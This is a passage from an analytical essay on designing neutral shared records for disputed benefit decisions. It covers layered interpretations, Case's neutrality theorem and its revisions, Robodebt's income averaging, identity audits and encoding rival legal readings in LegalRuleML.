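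When fields are split this way, staff who want to know whether the claimant owes money have to choose a reading and calculate the answer instead of looking up a single number. An agency can still store the calculated number for convenience, provided it keeps the number in the interpretive layer and labels it with the reading used to calculate it.

### From an impossibility theorem to a conditional result

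The argument for the restriction, in the form that Case defended by October 2026, uses two more terms. Referential commitments are the entries that identify things and keep track of them: identifiers, types, times, provenance and the relations among these. A permitted attribution is an entry of the form "x asserts p" for which the referential commitments already settle who made the assertion and what it was. The argument then has four premises:

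1. The record has to serve parties whose frameworks contradict each other, including frameworks that nobody knew about when designing it.
2. It can serve them all only if adding any one admissible framework produces no contradiction.
3. The referential commitments, taken together, do not contradict any admissible framework. Case calls this assumption Referential Common Ground.
4. A permitted attribution follows from the referential commitments, so adding it cannot create a new contradiction.

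If the premises hold, then, a record containing only referential commitments and permitted attributions has extension stability and, by the proof above, is neutral on every question that divides the frameworks. The argument does not show that a record must meet this restriction to be neutral.

The first version, from January 2026, made that stronger claim. The website of Structural Explainability, the paper's research project, presents the claim as an "impossibility theorem" in the project's *Neutral Substrate*. According to the theorem, any shared record that remains stable when incompatible frameworks extend it must be "pre-causal and pre-normative", meaning that it leaves claims about causes and duties to other layers without denying that causes or duties exist. Together with its converse, the theorem meant that a record is neutral if and only if it contains no causal or normative items.

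The project wrote a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The code classifies every item in a record as neutral, causal or normative. The proof also relies on three axioms, or assumptions, listed in Structural Explainability's *SE Theory*. Each half of the theorem depends on an axiom that can be false.

One half is the claim that a record containing a causal or normative item is not neutral. Proving this requires an admissible framework that denies the item, so that adding the framework produces a contradiction. According to Structural Explainability's *Conversion from Paper to Lean*, this half depends on the axiom "framework_relativity", which in effect supplies such a framework for every causal or normative item. But some of these items may have no admissible framework that denies them.

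In the benefit case, for example, none of the three readings makes 500 the amount due in either fortnight, so under all three, neither payment was correct. This is a legal claim about what the statute requires, but the record could state it without contradicting any of them. Under the January theorem, that record would still count as non-neutral.

Requiring frameworks to rest on evidence increases the number of causal claims that no framework denies, because a stricter admission test leaves fewer frameworks that could deny any particular claim. For example, it is hard to imagine an evidence-based framework denying that the agency's payment instruction caused money to reach the claimant's account.

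Leaving the legal claim out of the shared record is still a sensible precaution, because designers cannot foresee every legal argument. Someone might later argue, for example, that an agency's determination is correct in law until a formal review changes it, in which case 500 would have been due each time. But the possibility that such a framework will appear does not prove that one exists. The revised paper makes the same distinction, stating that a dispute over an interpretation does not prove the interpretation incompatible with an admissible framework.

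The other half of the theorem is that a record containing only neutral items is neutral. It rests on the axiom that no admissible framework denies a neutral item. An early glossary in Case's paper defined causal and normative claims as varying between frameworks, and the existence and identity of things as not varying. But people do dispute identity. Case's examples are whether two records describe the same event and whether an institution remains the same one after a merger. Labeling an item "neutral" in the code does not stop people from disputing it. The project's notes acknowledged that this half of the theorem fails where people dispute identity, but still treated the other half as sound wherever causes and norms are contested.

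A later revision kept the words "if and only if" but weakened the claim that only a restricted record could be neutral. It claimed instead that only a restricted record could be guaranteed neutral at design time, before anyone knows which frameworks will appear. The argument was that if a record had some further entry p, the paper's assumptions would not establish that p was compatible with every framework. Some other argument might still have shown that p was safe, but the revision had defined the guarantee as one that must come from the permitted kinds of entry, so the conclusion followed largely from the definition.

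By October, Case had given up this claim as well. The revised paper leaves the converse as an unproved hypothesis and does not rule out other neutral designs. It also distinguishes being neutral from being guaranteed neutral in advance, and it provides no such guarantee for the eligibility-denial example.

| Version | Claim | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | A record is neutral if and only if it contains no causal or normative items | Some admissible framework denies each causal or normative item, and none denies a neutral item |
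| Later revision | Neutrality is guaranteed at design time if and only if the record contains only referential commitments and permitted attributions | Referential Common Ground, and no contested causal or normative claim is guaranteed in advance to be compatible with every framework |
| October 2026 | A record that contains only referential commitments and permitted attributions is neutral | Referential Common Ground |

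With this change, an auditor who uses the paper to judge an existing system cannot conclude that an agency's record is biased just because it contains an unattributed causal claim. The auditor also has to find an admissible framework that the claim contradicts. In the benefit case, such a framework is easy to find for the entry "earnings, first fortnight: 0", because two of the three readings contradict it.

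### Why entries need checking together

Referential Common Ground is an assumption about the whole set of referential commitments. Checking entries one at a time, by asking whether any party would object to a particular date or identifier, can miss contradictions that arise only when several entries combine.

Another claimant's record contains three entries about one document: it is a genuine payslip, it covers days 8 to 21, and the employer issued it on day 20. A fraud investigator's framework includes the rule that employers issue genuine payslips only after the pay period has ended. The investigator can accept any one or two of these entries. A genuine payslip for days 8 to 21 could have a later issue date, a genuine payslip issued on day 20 could cover an earlier period, and a document with the stated period and issue date could be a forgery. But all three entries together contradict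 the rule, so the investigator cannot use the record even though no entry is objectionable on its own.

Attribution can solve the problem. The investigator can accept everything in the record if it states that the employer submitted the document as a payslip, but not that the document is genuine. The employer's supporters can still add that claim in their own layer.

One test per framework is enough to check the entries together, because if the complete set is consistent with a framework, so is every smaller selection from it. The test can still be difficult, and Case offers no general method for carrying it out. Nobody can run it for a framework that does not exist yet. A team can test the benefit record against the three known readings, but it has to argue from the nature of the entries that future readings will not conflict with them. Shift dates are fairly safe, because a new theory of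 what "earnings" means is unlikely to change which day someone worked.

A new entry can also make a record fail the test after it previously passed. In the payslip example, a record containing only the document's authenticity and pay period would be consistent with the investigator's rule until someone entered the issue date. Teams therefore need to repeat the test as they add entries.

### How much the revised result adds

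The October result is logically valid, but its assumptions already contain much of its conclusion. Case defines a permitted attribution as one that the referential commitments entail. Adding one to the record is therefore like adding "the wage was more than 1,000" to a record that already gives the wage as 1,400. This may be convenient, but it adds no information and cannot cause a new contradiction. The paper states that the referential commitments and the attribution together contradict a framework if and only if the referential commitments alone do.

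Without the attributions, the result is that a record made up of referential commitments contradicts no admissible framework if the commitments themselves contradict none. This does little more than restate the assumption. The other part of neutrality, that the record takes no side, follows from the short proof given earlier. Most of the difficulty is therefore in showing that the assumption holds for a particular record, which an agency cannot do by citing a theorem.

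*Referential Regimes* (Case, 2026), a companion paper on identity, also describes the result as conditional and says it does not supply identity criteria for any particular thing. The paper adds that sharing a label does not show that two parties mean the same thing by it, so agencies need independent grounds for saying when two records concern the same person, rule or event.

The Lean work has comparable limits. A successful check shows that a theorem follows from its axioms and definitions, but the project's notes describe axioms as assumptions about the field that Lean cannot verify. Structural Explainability's *Implementing 0.4.0* shows that, in the earlier code, the proof that a record of neutral items takes no side did little more than apply the axiom that nobody denies such items. The October paper's formalization proves that the restriction is sufficient for neutrality under Referential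 Common Ground. It states the converse, as "CharacterizationHypothesis", but does not prove it. It also does not prove that the referential commitments are free of causal and normative claims. If a programmer classified "earnings, first fortnight: 0" as a referential commitment, Lean would not detect the mistake, which would be the assumption that this entry is compatible with every reading.

The definition of a permitted attribution is more useful in practice than the theorem because it specifies what a record needs before it can report an assertion. Suppose the agency's record states that the agency told the claimant on day 35 that wages count when paid. This attribution is permitted only if the record already contains enough to establish who made the statement, when, and in what words, such as the letter itself and evidence of who sent it. If the claimant says that the statement came in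 a phone call and that the officer said something different, the parties disagree about the attribution itself, and Case would exclude it from the shared record in that form. The record could instead contain both the claimant's and the officer's accounts of the call, each attributed to the person who gave it, as long as nobody disputes that they gave those accounts.

### The adopted reading as the agency's own act

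Attribution could also help an agency avoid responsibility. If the record attributes every legal claim to a source, an agency that has to defend its demand for 25 might reply that its database only contains claims from a policy manual, a software supplier or a lawyer. The record would give a source for each of the three readings but would not show which one the agency had used.

Case's scheme does not prevent this on its own. It allows a record to include the decision, its time, the system involved and the policy or rule cited. But in the benefit case, the agency and the claimant would cite the same section of the same statute, so naming the section does not show how the agency interpreted it.

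The record therefore also needs an entry for the adopted reading, meaning the one the decision-maker applied in the case. In the benefit case, the entry could be: "On day 35, the agency's director of debt decisions applied the reading 'counted when paid' to both fortnights and claimed 25 from the claimant." This reports an event, so it belongs in the shared record. A claimant who believes that the statute spreads wages over the pay period can accept the whole entry, but would have to reject one stating that 25 was due because wages count when paid.

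Adopting a reading is different from asserting one. An agency may assert several readings at once, for example by printing one in its manual and arguing for another in court in case the first fails. But in any one decision, it has to use some method to calculate the amount. The entry for the adopted reading identifies that method and the official answerable for it. Without the entry, the agency could choose which of its assertions to defend, and a claimant would have trouble demanding a justification.

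If the agency counted wages when paid but later defended the debt of 25 by arguing that wages count when worked, attributions alone would show only that it had asserted both readings. The dated entry would show that the agency used "counted when paid" on day 35 and made the other argument later. If the agency then tried to recover an overpayment of 325 for the first fortnight alone, the claimant could point out that the agency had underpaid that fortnight by 300 under the reading it had adopted.

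The agency should write the entry when it makes the decision, because an official who writes it after an appeal has begun may be tempted to pick whichever reading is easiest to defend. The entry should identify the decision, the date, the reading and the responsible official. It should not name the programmer or the supplier as having adopted the reading, because the agency put the reading into effect by issuing a decision based on it. If the programmer or the supplier introduced the reading, the agency can record that separately.

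Sometimes no official will have chosen a reading, because a programmer settled the question without noticing it. The entry can then state that the agency issued the decision using a certain version of the program, and that officials identified the reading only later, on a stated date. It should not describe the reading as a deliberate choice. The agency is still responsible for the decision, and an appeal body can see that nobody with legal authority considered the question in advance.

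An official may also declare one reading of the law while the program applies another. The record can state that the official made the declaration, but this does not prove how the program reached its result. A tester can find out which reading the program applied by rerunning a copy of the case, changing one fact at a time. The record should keep both the declaration and the program version so that testers can still make this check. A mismatch could give the claimant grounds for appeal even if the total is right.

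## Choosing the facts and identities that every reading will use

A tester can rerun a case under another reading only if the record holds the facts that reading uses. Extension stability does not guarantee this, because even an empty record passes the stability test by contradicting no framework. The designers of a shared record S must therefore also require that, for every reading F the record should serve, S ∪ F entails an answer to the question in dispute. In the benefit case, the answer is the amount due for each fortnight.

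When designers leave an entry out of the shared record, they remove a possible contradiction, but they may also remove a fact that someone's reading depends on.

### How fine the facts must be

Suppose the agency had copied only the total and the pay period from the payslip. The table shows the benefit due in the first and second fortnights under each reading as the agency adds facts.

| Facts in the record | Spread evenly | Counted when worked | Counted when paid |
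|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of 1,400 for days 8 to 21 | 525 and 525 | No answer | No answer |
| The same, plus the shift dates | 525 and 525 | 175 and 800 | No answer |
| The same, plus the shift dates and the payment date | 525 and 525 | 175 and 800 | 800 and 175 |

The first row is true and consistent with every reading. But an official who has only that row can calculate the result under only one reading, and may not realise that the others exist. A coarse record can therefore favour one side even when the other side disputes nothing in it.

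The agency should keep facts at the level of detail at which the source supplied them and calculate totals when it needs them, because nobody can recover individual shifts from a total. Whether that detail is enough depends on the boundaries each reading uses. Dates are enough for the benefit case because every shift falls inside one fortnight. For a night shift that began on day 14 and ended on day 15, the record would need start and end times. If the claimant had worked some shifts in each fortnight, the record would also need the pay for each shift, since weekend shifts may pay more.

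A workable method is to list the readings that people have already argued for, note the boundary each one uses, and record facts finely enough to place them on one side or the other, though no level of detail will serve every reading that someone might invent later. Employers and claimants have to supply this detail, and it can be intrusive, since a log of someone's shifts reveals when that person is away from home. An agency can limit the intrusion by asking for more detail only where the readings give different amounts. For someone who earns the same wage every fortnight all year, the three readings give the same amount in nearly every fortnight.

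Some facts will still be missing, and the record should show this. An entry such as "shift dates unknown; the agency asked the employer on day 30 and had no reply by day 44" may affect the outcome, because a law can prescribe what to do when nobody can establish a date. The High Court of Australia's fallback to the date of receipt is one such rule. If an official estimates the missing dates, the estimate belongs in the interpretive layer with its method and the official's name.

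### Annual income in place of fortnightly facts

Australia's Robodebt scheme used estimates in place of missing facts and then demanded money based on them. The Department of Human Services ran the scheme from about July 2015 to November 2019 to find and recover overpaid benefits. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly among the year's fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. The person was then invited to explain any difference. If they could not, the department demanded repayment.

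The division is accurate only if someone earns the same amount every fortnight. According to ANU Reporter's *income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, social security researcher Peter Whiteford analysed government data from the period and found that almost no benefit recipients with income had completely stable earnings. Many people also received benefits for only part of a year. One was Deanna Amato, whose 2019 test case led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful. In evidence quoted by Austaxpolicy, Amato said that she had worked full-time for six months and then stopped to study, and that the department had averaged her pay over the whole year.

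The formula from the benefit case shows how large such an error can be. Suppose a worker earns 1,400 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, is paid in the same fortnight as the work, and then leaves the job and draws the full benefit of 800 for the other 13. The year's income is 18,200, which averages 700 over 26 fortnights. The benefit at an income of 700 would be 525, so the system would find an overpayment of 275 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit. That totals 3,575, although the worker owes nothing under any of the three readings of the invented statute.

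That includes the "spread evenly" reading, which spreads a wage over the pay period printed on the payslip. It resembles Robodebt's averaging, which was a guess about when people had earned their money, but this reading is a claim about what the statute counts as earnings.

Using the dates of the job would have prevented the error of 3,575. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* quotes the official inquiry's explanation that the system often did average over an employment period if the employer had given one. But that period might not match the time the person worked, and even a correct period doesn't show how a casual worker's hours varied within it.

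The department usually had sufficiently detailed facts already, because recipients had reported their income for each fortnight. People do misreport, so the tax data were useful evidence, but an annual total doesn't show when the income was earned. Suppose a claimant receives the invented benefit all year and reports 10,000, while employers report 18,200. If the employers are right, the claimant left out 8,200. The debt could then be as much as 4,100 or nothing, depending on which fortnights the missing income belongs to. Earnings of 1,750 in a fortnight already reduce the benefit to zero, so any extra income in that fortnight adds nothing to the debt.

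According to the passages that Self Employed Australia reproduces, compliance officers before Robodebt dealt with recipients and asked employers for information to establish whether a debt existed. They used averaging in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement that it reflected actual income. Robodebt made the annual tax data the primary source and left recipients to disprove it, sometimes for periods five years earlier. The scheme began with 866,857 possible overpayments, although a discrepancy did not necessarily mean an overpayment. Pilot results implied that 60 percent of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. The Royal Commission called this use of averaging "essentially unfair".

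In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Federal Court judge Beach (2026) found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion in debts from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. According to the extracts that Self Employed Australia reproduces, the government settled a class action over the Robodebt scheme in November 2020, on the day set for trial, and agreed to pay $112 million on top of the refunds it had already promised. The Federal Court approved that settlement in June 2021. In June 2026 Beach approved a new settlement that sets aside $475 million for compensation.

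Averaging is not always unlawful. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) explains that a debt decision was invalid if the government relied solely on averaged tax data and had no other evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant fortnightly amount. A salaried employee's twelve identical monthly payslips are such evidence.

A shared record could have kept the reported earnings apart from the averaged figure. It would have held the annual total, attributed to the employer's tax return, and the fortnightly amounts, attributed to the recipient. The averaged figure would have gone in the interpretive layer, with the assumption of constant earnings, the evidence for that assumption and the official who relied on it. In hundreds of thousands of cases, the evidence entry would have been blank. A recipient's silence would have been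 recorded as "no reply by this date", rather than as confirmation of the average.

The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) similarly recommends, at the policy level, that the agencies document the basis for the assumptions and inputs behind budget measures of this kind, including data sources, and open the rules in automated systems to independent experts. But better records alone would probably not have stopped the scheme. Beach notes that the government continued it despite legal advice and numerous tribunal decisions against averaging.

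### The events approach in accounting

Accountants argued about the same choice in the 1960s. *An "Events" Approach to Basic Accounting Theory*, a 1969 article by George Sorter, describes a split within a committee on accounting theory. What Sorter called the "Value" school assumed that accountants know users' needs well enough to work out the best figures for them, such as a single figure for income. The "Events" school, which included Sorter, wanted accounts to describe the relevant economic events, so that people making different decisions could derive different values.

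For example, a shop buys ten lamps at 5 each, later buys ten more at 7 each, and then sells ten. The lamps sold cost 50 if the shop treats the oldest as sold first, 70 if it treats the newest as sold first, and 60 at the average price. A ledger that lists both purchases supports all three methods, but one that shows only "20 lamps bought for 120" supports only the average, just as a pay-period total supports only the reading that spreads wages evenly.

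William McCarthy's resources-events-agents model of 1982 turned this idea into a database design. It stores resources such as goods and cash, events such as purchases and payments, the agents who take part in those events, and the links among all three. A program can derive debits, credits and account balances from the events, so the model does not treat them as basic data. McCarthy intended it for databases that accountants share with other staff, who need data on the same events for other purposes.

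In the benefit case, the claimant, the employer and the agency are the agents, and the money is the resource. The shifts, the wage payment and the two benefit payments are events. "Earnings for the fortnight" is a valuation, which each reading derives in its own way.

The accounting precedent supports storing events once. But Sorter wanted accounts to report "relevant" events, and somebody has to decide which events those are and what to call them, a difficulty that matters more in law. If a shop delivers a lamp to a customer who may return it within a month, one accountant may record a sale and another a loan.

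### Categories that carry a legal judgement

Many fields in government databases hold conclusions of this kind. "Household", "employee" and "disability" are legal tests as well as descriptions, and the test may differ from one statute to another. A courier could be an employee for tax purposes and a contractor under employment law. A single yes-or-no field cannot hold both answers or show which statute its answer came from.

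The remedy is the same as for other disputed conclusions. The record stores what people observed and attributes the category to whoever applied it.

| Category | Observations the record could hold | Attributed entry |
|---|---|---|
| Household | Both names are on the lease; each person buys food separately; one pays the other 300 a fortnight | The agency classed the two as one household on day 10, under a named section |
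| Employee | The courier owns the van, wears the company's uniform and may refuse jobs | The tax authority classed the courier as an employee on a given date, for a named tax |
| Disability | The claimant stopped after 40 metres in a walking test | A named assessor concluded that the claimant met the test in a named statute |

A critic can object that the middle column is full of interpretation too. A lease is a legal instrument, and "buys food separately" depends on what counts as separate. The objection applies even to the benefit case. If the company says the claimant was an independent contractor, recording that "the employer issued a payslip" already concedes that the claimant was an employee.

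An entry can contain some interpretation, as long as it isn't the interpretation that the parties are disputing. In *On Brute Facts* (1958), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that facts are "brute" only relative to other descriptions. The fact that a grocer supplied potatoes is brute relative to the claim that the customer owes money for them, but the supply itself consists of simpler facts, such as someone leaving potatoes at the customer's house. A record can likewise replace a disputed description with simpler facts. If the parties dispute whether the claimant was an employee, the record can state that the company transferred 1,400 to the claimant's account on a certain day and sent a document headed "payslip". If nobody disputes employment, the record can use the word "employer".

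Attributing claims to their sources works for a large share of ordinary disputes, but one limit is that a record cannot attribute every claim. The entry "the agency classed the courier as a contractor" has to identify the agency, the courier and the date. If each of these needed its own source, the record would need further entries to identify those sources, and so on endlessly. The record must therefore include some claims as fact, without attribution, and a party who rejects those claims cannot use it.

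A more serious limit of attribution is that it cannot supply facts nobody collected. An assessor who thinks disability means difficulty walking will measure how far a claimant can walk and may never ask about pain the next day. The entries could all be accurate and properly attributed, yet a claimant whose reading of the statute depends on pain would find nothing in them to support it. Letting claimants add their own observations helps, provided they can do so before the evidence disappears.

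For some legal tests, there are also no neutral observations to record. A statute may require a decision on whether a person could manage 15 hours of work a week, or whether two people are committed to a shared life. Two assessors can interview the same person and write down different things, because each notices what seems important. The record can include both reports, with the assessors' names. But even the assessors may be unable to separate what they saw from what they concluded, so the supposed facts remain part of the dispute.

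Finally, a database's structure can build in a category without recording its source. If the agency opens one file per household, two people who say they live separately will still share a file number. To avoid this, the agency can keep one file per person and store the household classification as a link between the files that names its source.

### When two records concern the same thing

Choosing identifiers also involves judgement, because they determine what the system counts as one thing. Self Employed Australia reproduces a summary of a whistleblower's complaints about Robodebt. The first of the five system errors it lists is the doubling of income through mistakes in identifying employers. If a payslip gives a company's trading name and a tax return gives its legal name, a program may conclude that the person had two jobs. In the benefit case, it would count 2,800 where the employer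 paid 1,400, and the amounts would be wrong under every reading.

In *Substrate Stability Under Persistent Disagreement*, Case (2026) argued that a neutral record for accountability must be able to identify exactly six kinds of things: parties that can bear obligations, sources of authority such as rules, things that people act on, events, scopes of application, and descriptive records. If designers merged any two of these, Case argued, they would have to bring the distinction back through a hidden flag. For instance, a table that mixed parties with rules would need a field such as "isParty" to tell them apart, and people could disagree about how to fill it in.

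The number six followed largely from the paper's assumptions. The paper began with a list of things that accountability requires, turned it into six kinds, and ruled out using flags to combine them. A designer who accepts a well-documented flag has no reason to accept that all six kinds are necessary. Case's later version of the paper, *Referential Regimes*, no longer argues that they are, and presents the six as a selection for analysis. It also accepts that a system may keep two standards of identity side by side if it labels them. The list is still a useful reminder that a rule, a decision applying it and the document reporting that decision need separate identifiers.

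Case compares two standards for deciding when two texts are versions of the same rule. Under content-fixed identity, they count as the same rule if they require the same things, even if the drafters arrange them differently. Under structure-fixed identity, they count as the same rule if they are organised into the same sections and subsections.

If the legislature splits the earnings section of the benefit statute into two subsections without changing what it requires, the rule is still the same by content but new by structure. If the legislature instead keeps the layout and raises the earnings limit from 150 to 200, the rule is different by content but the same by structure. Neither standard is therefore stricter in every case. Someone comparing payments over time will usually want to identify rules by content, while an editor who maintains citations may prefer structure.

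Content-fixed identity can cause trouble in a record that opposed parties must share, because they may disagree about whether the content changed. Suppose a redraft replaces "earnings for the fortnight" with "earnings received in the fortnight". The agency may argue that this only clarifies the old rule, and the claimant that it changes the law. Giving both texts one identifier would adopt the agency's view. To avoid this, the record can give each enacted text its own identifier, with its exact words and starting date, and state who makes any claim that two texts express the same rule. Case likewise holds that someone must assess whether a revision preserves the content, because calling it a "refinement" does not establish that it does.

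### Comparing declared sameness with the software

A system's documentation may state one standard of identity while its software applies another. *Operational Identity* describes an audit that detects this by comparing two groupings of the same records. The first puts together records that should count as one thing under the declared standard and the revision history. The second puts together records that the software treats as one thing, based on the identifiers it assigns and how it resolves references. Ordinary checks can miss a mismatch because the records may still be accurate and consistent, with every revision logged.

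The paper's example has three records of a reporting rule. Record r₀ is the original, r₁ adds subsections and renumbers the sections but keeps the content, and r₂ rewords one sentence of the original for clarity but keeps the content and structure. The system declares content-fixed identity, so all three should count as one rule.

The database also has a "ruleTextVersion" field, which increases whenever the stored text changes. This is harmless if staff use it only to display the right text. In the example, however, the application also uses it to assign the rule's identifier, so each change of text creates a new rule.

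| Standard | How it groups the three records |
|---|---|
| Content-fixed, as declared | {r₀, r₁, r₂} |
| Structure-fixed | {r₀, r₂} and {r₁} |
| What the application does | {r₀}, {r₁} and {r₂} |

The test is whether the software ever separates records that the declared standard puts together. Write r ~ s if the declaration treats r and s as the same thing, and T(r) for the software's treatment of r in matters of identity. The software is faithful to the declaration if, for every pair of records:

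r ~ s implies T(r) = T(s)

One counterexample to this is r₀ and r₁, which should be the same rule but have different identifiers. A reviewer who looked up every filing judged under r₀ would miss those judged under r₁.

The audit has three possible verdicts. PASS means the auditor checked everything required and found no such pair, and FAIL means at least one exists. INDETERMINATE means the auditor could not decide, perhaps because the supplier treats the code as a trade secret or because nobody has verified what a revision changed. The disputed redraft of the benefit statute would lead to this verdict, since the auditor could not confirm that its content stayed the same. *Operational Identity* requires INDETERMINATE to be reported separately from PASS, because otherwise a system that nobody could examine would look like one that complied.

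The version-field example is a FAIL, and the auditor should compare all three records before recommending a repair. The software separates r₀ from r₂ even though they have the same structure, so declaring structure-fixed identity would also misdescribe it. An auditor who looked only at r₀ and r₁ might miss this and recommend that declaration. The operator has three options. It can stop using the version field to assign identifiers, which restores the declared standard. It can declare structure-fixed identity and change the software so that rewording no longer creates a new rule. Or it can declare that any change of text makes a new rule, and justify that choice.

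The audit checks only for wrongful separation. It does not penalize a field for failing to distinguish two different rules, because another field may distinguish them. This is reasonable for a single field, but it leaves a gap that matters in law. A system that declares content-fixed identity could keep one identifier for the earnings section after the limit rises from 150 to 200. It would then have merged two rules that its own standard separates, and it could still get a PASS. An agency therefore needs another check for rules that changed while their identifiers did not.

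A PASS can also become a FAIL without any change to the software. Suppose an agency takes over three texts from regional offices, with no record of how they are related. The declared standard treats them as separate rules, the software gives each its own identifier, and the audit returns PASS. An archivist then documents that the second text was a rewording of the first, and the third a rewording of the second. All three now count as one rule under the declared standard, but they still have three identifiers, so the verdict becomes FAIL. Adding history can only join declared groups, so it can reveal new failures but cannot remove existing ones.

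A PASS may also be overturned because the auditor did not know everything the software does. For example, the operator might describe the version field as a display aid, and someone might later discover that the program also uses it to assign identifiers. An auditor who tests fields one at a time would also miss two fields that determine an identifier only in combination. The agency should store each PASS with its date, the revision history, and the fields and uses the auditor examined, and repeat the audit when the history, fields or uses change.

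## Recording each reading of the law as a separate layer

Calculating an amount due from a shared record requires a reading of the statute, so an agency has to store each reading as carefully as it stores the facts.

*Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level* (2026), a study of decisions by Germany's constitutional court, defines a reading as the court's own assertion that a particular provision, in the abstract, has a particular content. The definition also works for readings by agencies and claimants. The words "in the abstract" exclude the results of applying a reading to a case. For example, an official might apply the reading "wages count when paid" to the record and get the result "this claimant's earnings in the first fortnight were 0".

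The study also shows why each entry should be about one provision. The court stated that section 46 of the electoral act lets a member lose a seat when officials redetermine an election result. It used this reading of section 46 as an argument about the words "electoral act" in section 37, so the entry should have section 37 as its subject and list section 46 among its grounds.

### Filling in an entry

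The first field holds the exact words in dispute, with the provision's identifier and version. It must also include transitional rules, which are easy to miss. In Korea, amending laws end with addenda, and the official consolidated text lists old addenda at the end instead of merging them into the provisions they affect. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) examines which Korean companies count as small or medium-sized. A 2014 addendum let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep that status until 31 March 2018, even if they were too big under the new ones. A programmer who stored only the main provision would have misclassified those companies for more than three years.

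The next entry is the reading itself, in a sentence that its opponents would accept as fair. The layer needs separate fields for the source, meaning whoever asserted the reading, and the authority, meaning the legal effect of that assertion. For example, Korea's Ministry of Government Legislation issues numbered and dated interpretations. According to Bae, the administration generally follows them, but they do not bind the courts.

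The entry also needs a jurisdiction, the date the source asserted the reading, and the period whose events the reading covers. The date and the period can be years apart, since a court may rule this year on what a statute meant in an earlier year.

The code field names the exact version of the program that applies the reading. The tests list the results this program should give on stated facts, and every pair of rival readings needs at least one test on which they differ. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) describes a way to find such tests automatically. The method compares several formal versions of one European Union provision, all written by language models, to find inputs on which their results differ. A model then turns each difference into a concrete scenario so that a person can judge which interpretation is more faithful to the text.

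The last field, status, is safer as a list of dated acts showing who adopted, contested or overruled the reading, and in which case. A single word such as "adopted" is not enough, because a reading can be adopted and contested at the same time.

In the benefit case, all three entries concern the words "earnings for the fortnight" in section 9 of the invented statute, in the version in force on days 1 to 28. They all apply throughout the country.

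| Field | Spread evenly | Counted when worked | Counted when paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | A wage counts in equal parts on each day of the pay period | A wage counts in the fortnight when the claimant did the work | A wage counts in the fortnight when the employer paid it |
| Source | The claimant's letter of day 40 | A tribunal's decision in another person's appeal, issued before day 1 | The agency's policy manual, version 4, issued before day 1 |
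| Authority | A party's argument, which binds nobody | Binds the parties to that appeal | Directs the agency's staff but does not bind courts |
| Period covered | Both fortnights | All fortnights under this version | All fortnights under this version |
| Code | earnings_spread, version 1 | earnings_worked, version 1 | earnings_paid, version 3 |
| Test: benefit due in each fortnight of this case | 525 and 525 | 175 and 800 | 800 and 175 |
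| Status | Asserted by the claimant on day 40; no ruling yet | Applied by the tribunal in one appeal; the agency does not follow it in other cases | Adopted by the director of debt decisions on day 35; contested by the claimant on day 40 |

The code for the first reading needs extra care because the agency would probably write it, although the reading is the claimant's. The claimant or an adviser should be able to confirm that the program calculates what the letter argues for.

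An agency can also test a reading against what people did, as long as it labels the result as evidence of practice. One sentence in the Korean addendum denies its beneficiaries the three-year grace period that companies normally get when they outgrow the size limits. This could mean that they cannot use the grace period while the addendum protects them, or that they can never use it. Bae coded both readings and found 189 annual company reports where they led to different results. The companies' own statements fitted the "never" reading in 130 reports and the other reading in 59. Bae treats this as leaning towards the "never" reading without settling the question. He is right to be cautious, because many companies can make the same mistake, just as Australia's benefits agency repeated one for decades.

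### Linking rival readings to their text and source

An ordinary database table can hold these entries. Agencies that want to exchange them with others can use LegalRuleML, a format for writing legal rules in XML, the tagged text that many computer systems use to exchange data. OASIS's *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* (2021) defines the format, and OASIS is an industry body that sets data standards. The element called "Alternatives" groups different interpretations of the same text. In shortened form, the benefit case might look like this:

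```xml
<lrml:Alternatives key="earnings-readings">
  <lrml:fromLegalSources keyref="#section9-v1"/>
  <lrml:hasAlternative keyref="#spread"/>
  <lrml:hasAlternative keyref="#worked"/>
  <lrml:hasAlternative keyref="#paid"/>
</lrml:Alternatives>

<lrml:Context key="paid-context">
  <lrml:appliesSource keyref="#section9-v1"/>
  <lrml:appliesTemporalCharacteristics keyref="#v1-dates"/>
  <lrml:appliesAuthority keyref="#benefits-agency"/>
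  <lrml:appliesJurisdiction keyref="#whole-country"/>
  <lrml:appliesAlternatives keyref="#earnings-readings"/>
  <lrml:inScope keyref="#paid"/>
</lrml:Context>
```

The first block links section 9 to three rules, whose content appears elsewhere in the file. The second block, a "Context", attaches the dates, authority and jurisdiction to the rule that counts wages when paid. Each of the other two rules would have its own context.

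Alternatives differ from exceptions, which LegalRuleML handles by letting one rule override another. Palmirani (2024), in *A LegalRuleML specialisation for reporting obligations*, gives an example of exceptions from European energy law. A general rule sets up regional groups, a second rule exempts Cyprus and Malta, and a third ends the exemption when the country is connected to the European gas network or at the end of 2029, whichever comes first. All three rules are valid together and belong to one reading. The three readings of "earnings", by contrast, are rivals, and recording two of them as exceptions to the third would misstate the dispute. Palmirani also distinguishes four patterns of alternatives, because a reading may rest on one provision or several and may need one rule or a set of them.

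LegalRuleML's main advantage is that its fields already match most of the template. However, Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, in *An Experimental Analysis of the Legal Coding Process* (2025), had people code in a logical notation instead because they found LegalRuleML wordier and less transparent. Another drawback is that LegalRuleML only describes rules, so a program has to translate them before it can calculate anything. *Enabling Reasoning with LegalRuleML* (2017) sets out such a translation.

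Named graphs are a more general tool. In the web data format RDF, each statement is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "section 9", "counts wages by", "payment date". A named graph is a set of triples with its own identifier, so other statements can describe the whole set. PROV-O, a provenance vocabulary from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), has standard terms for these descriptions, including who a thing is attributed to, when someone produced it and what it derives from. The agency could put the claimant's, the tribunal's and the manual's readings in separate graphs and attribute each graph to its source.

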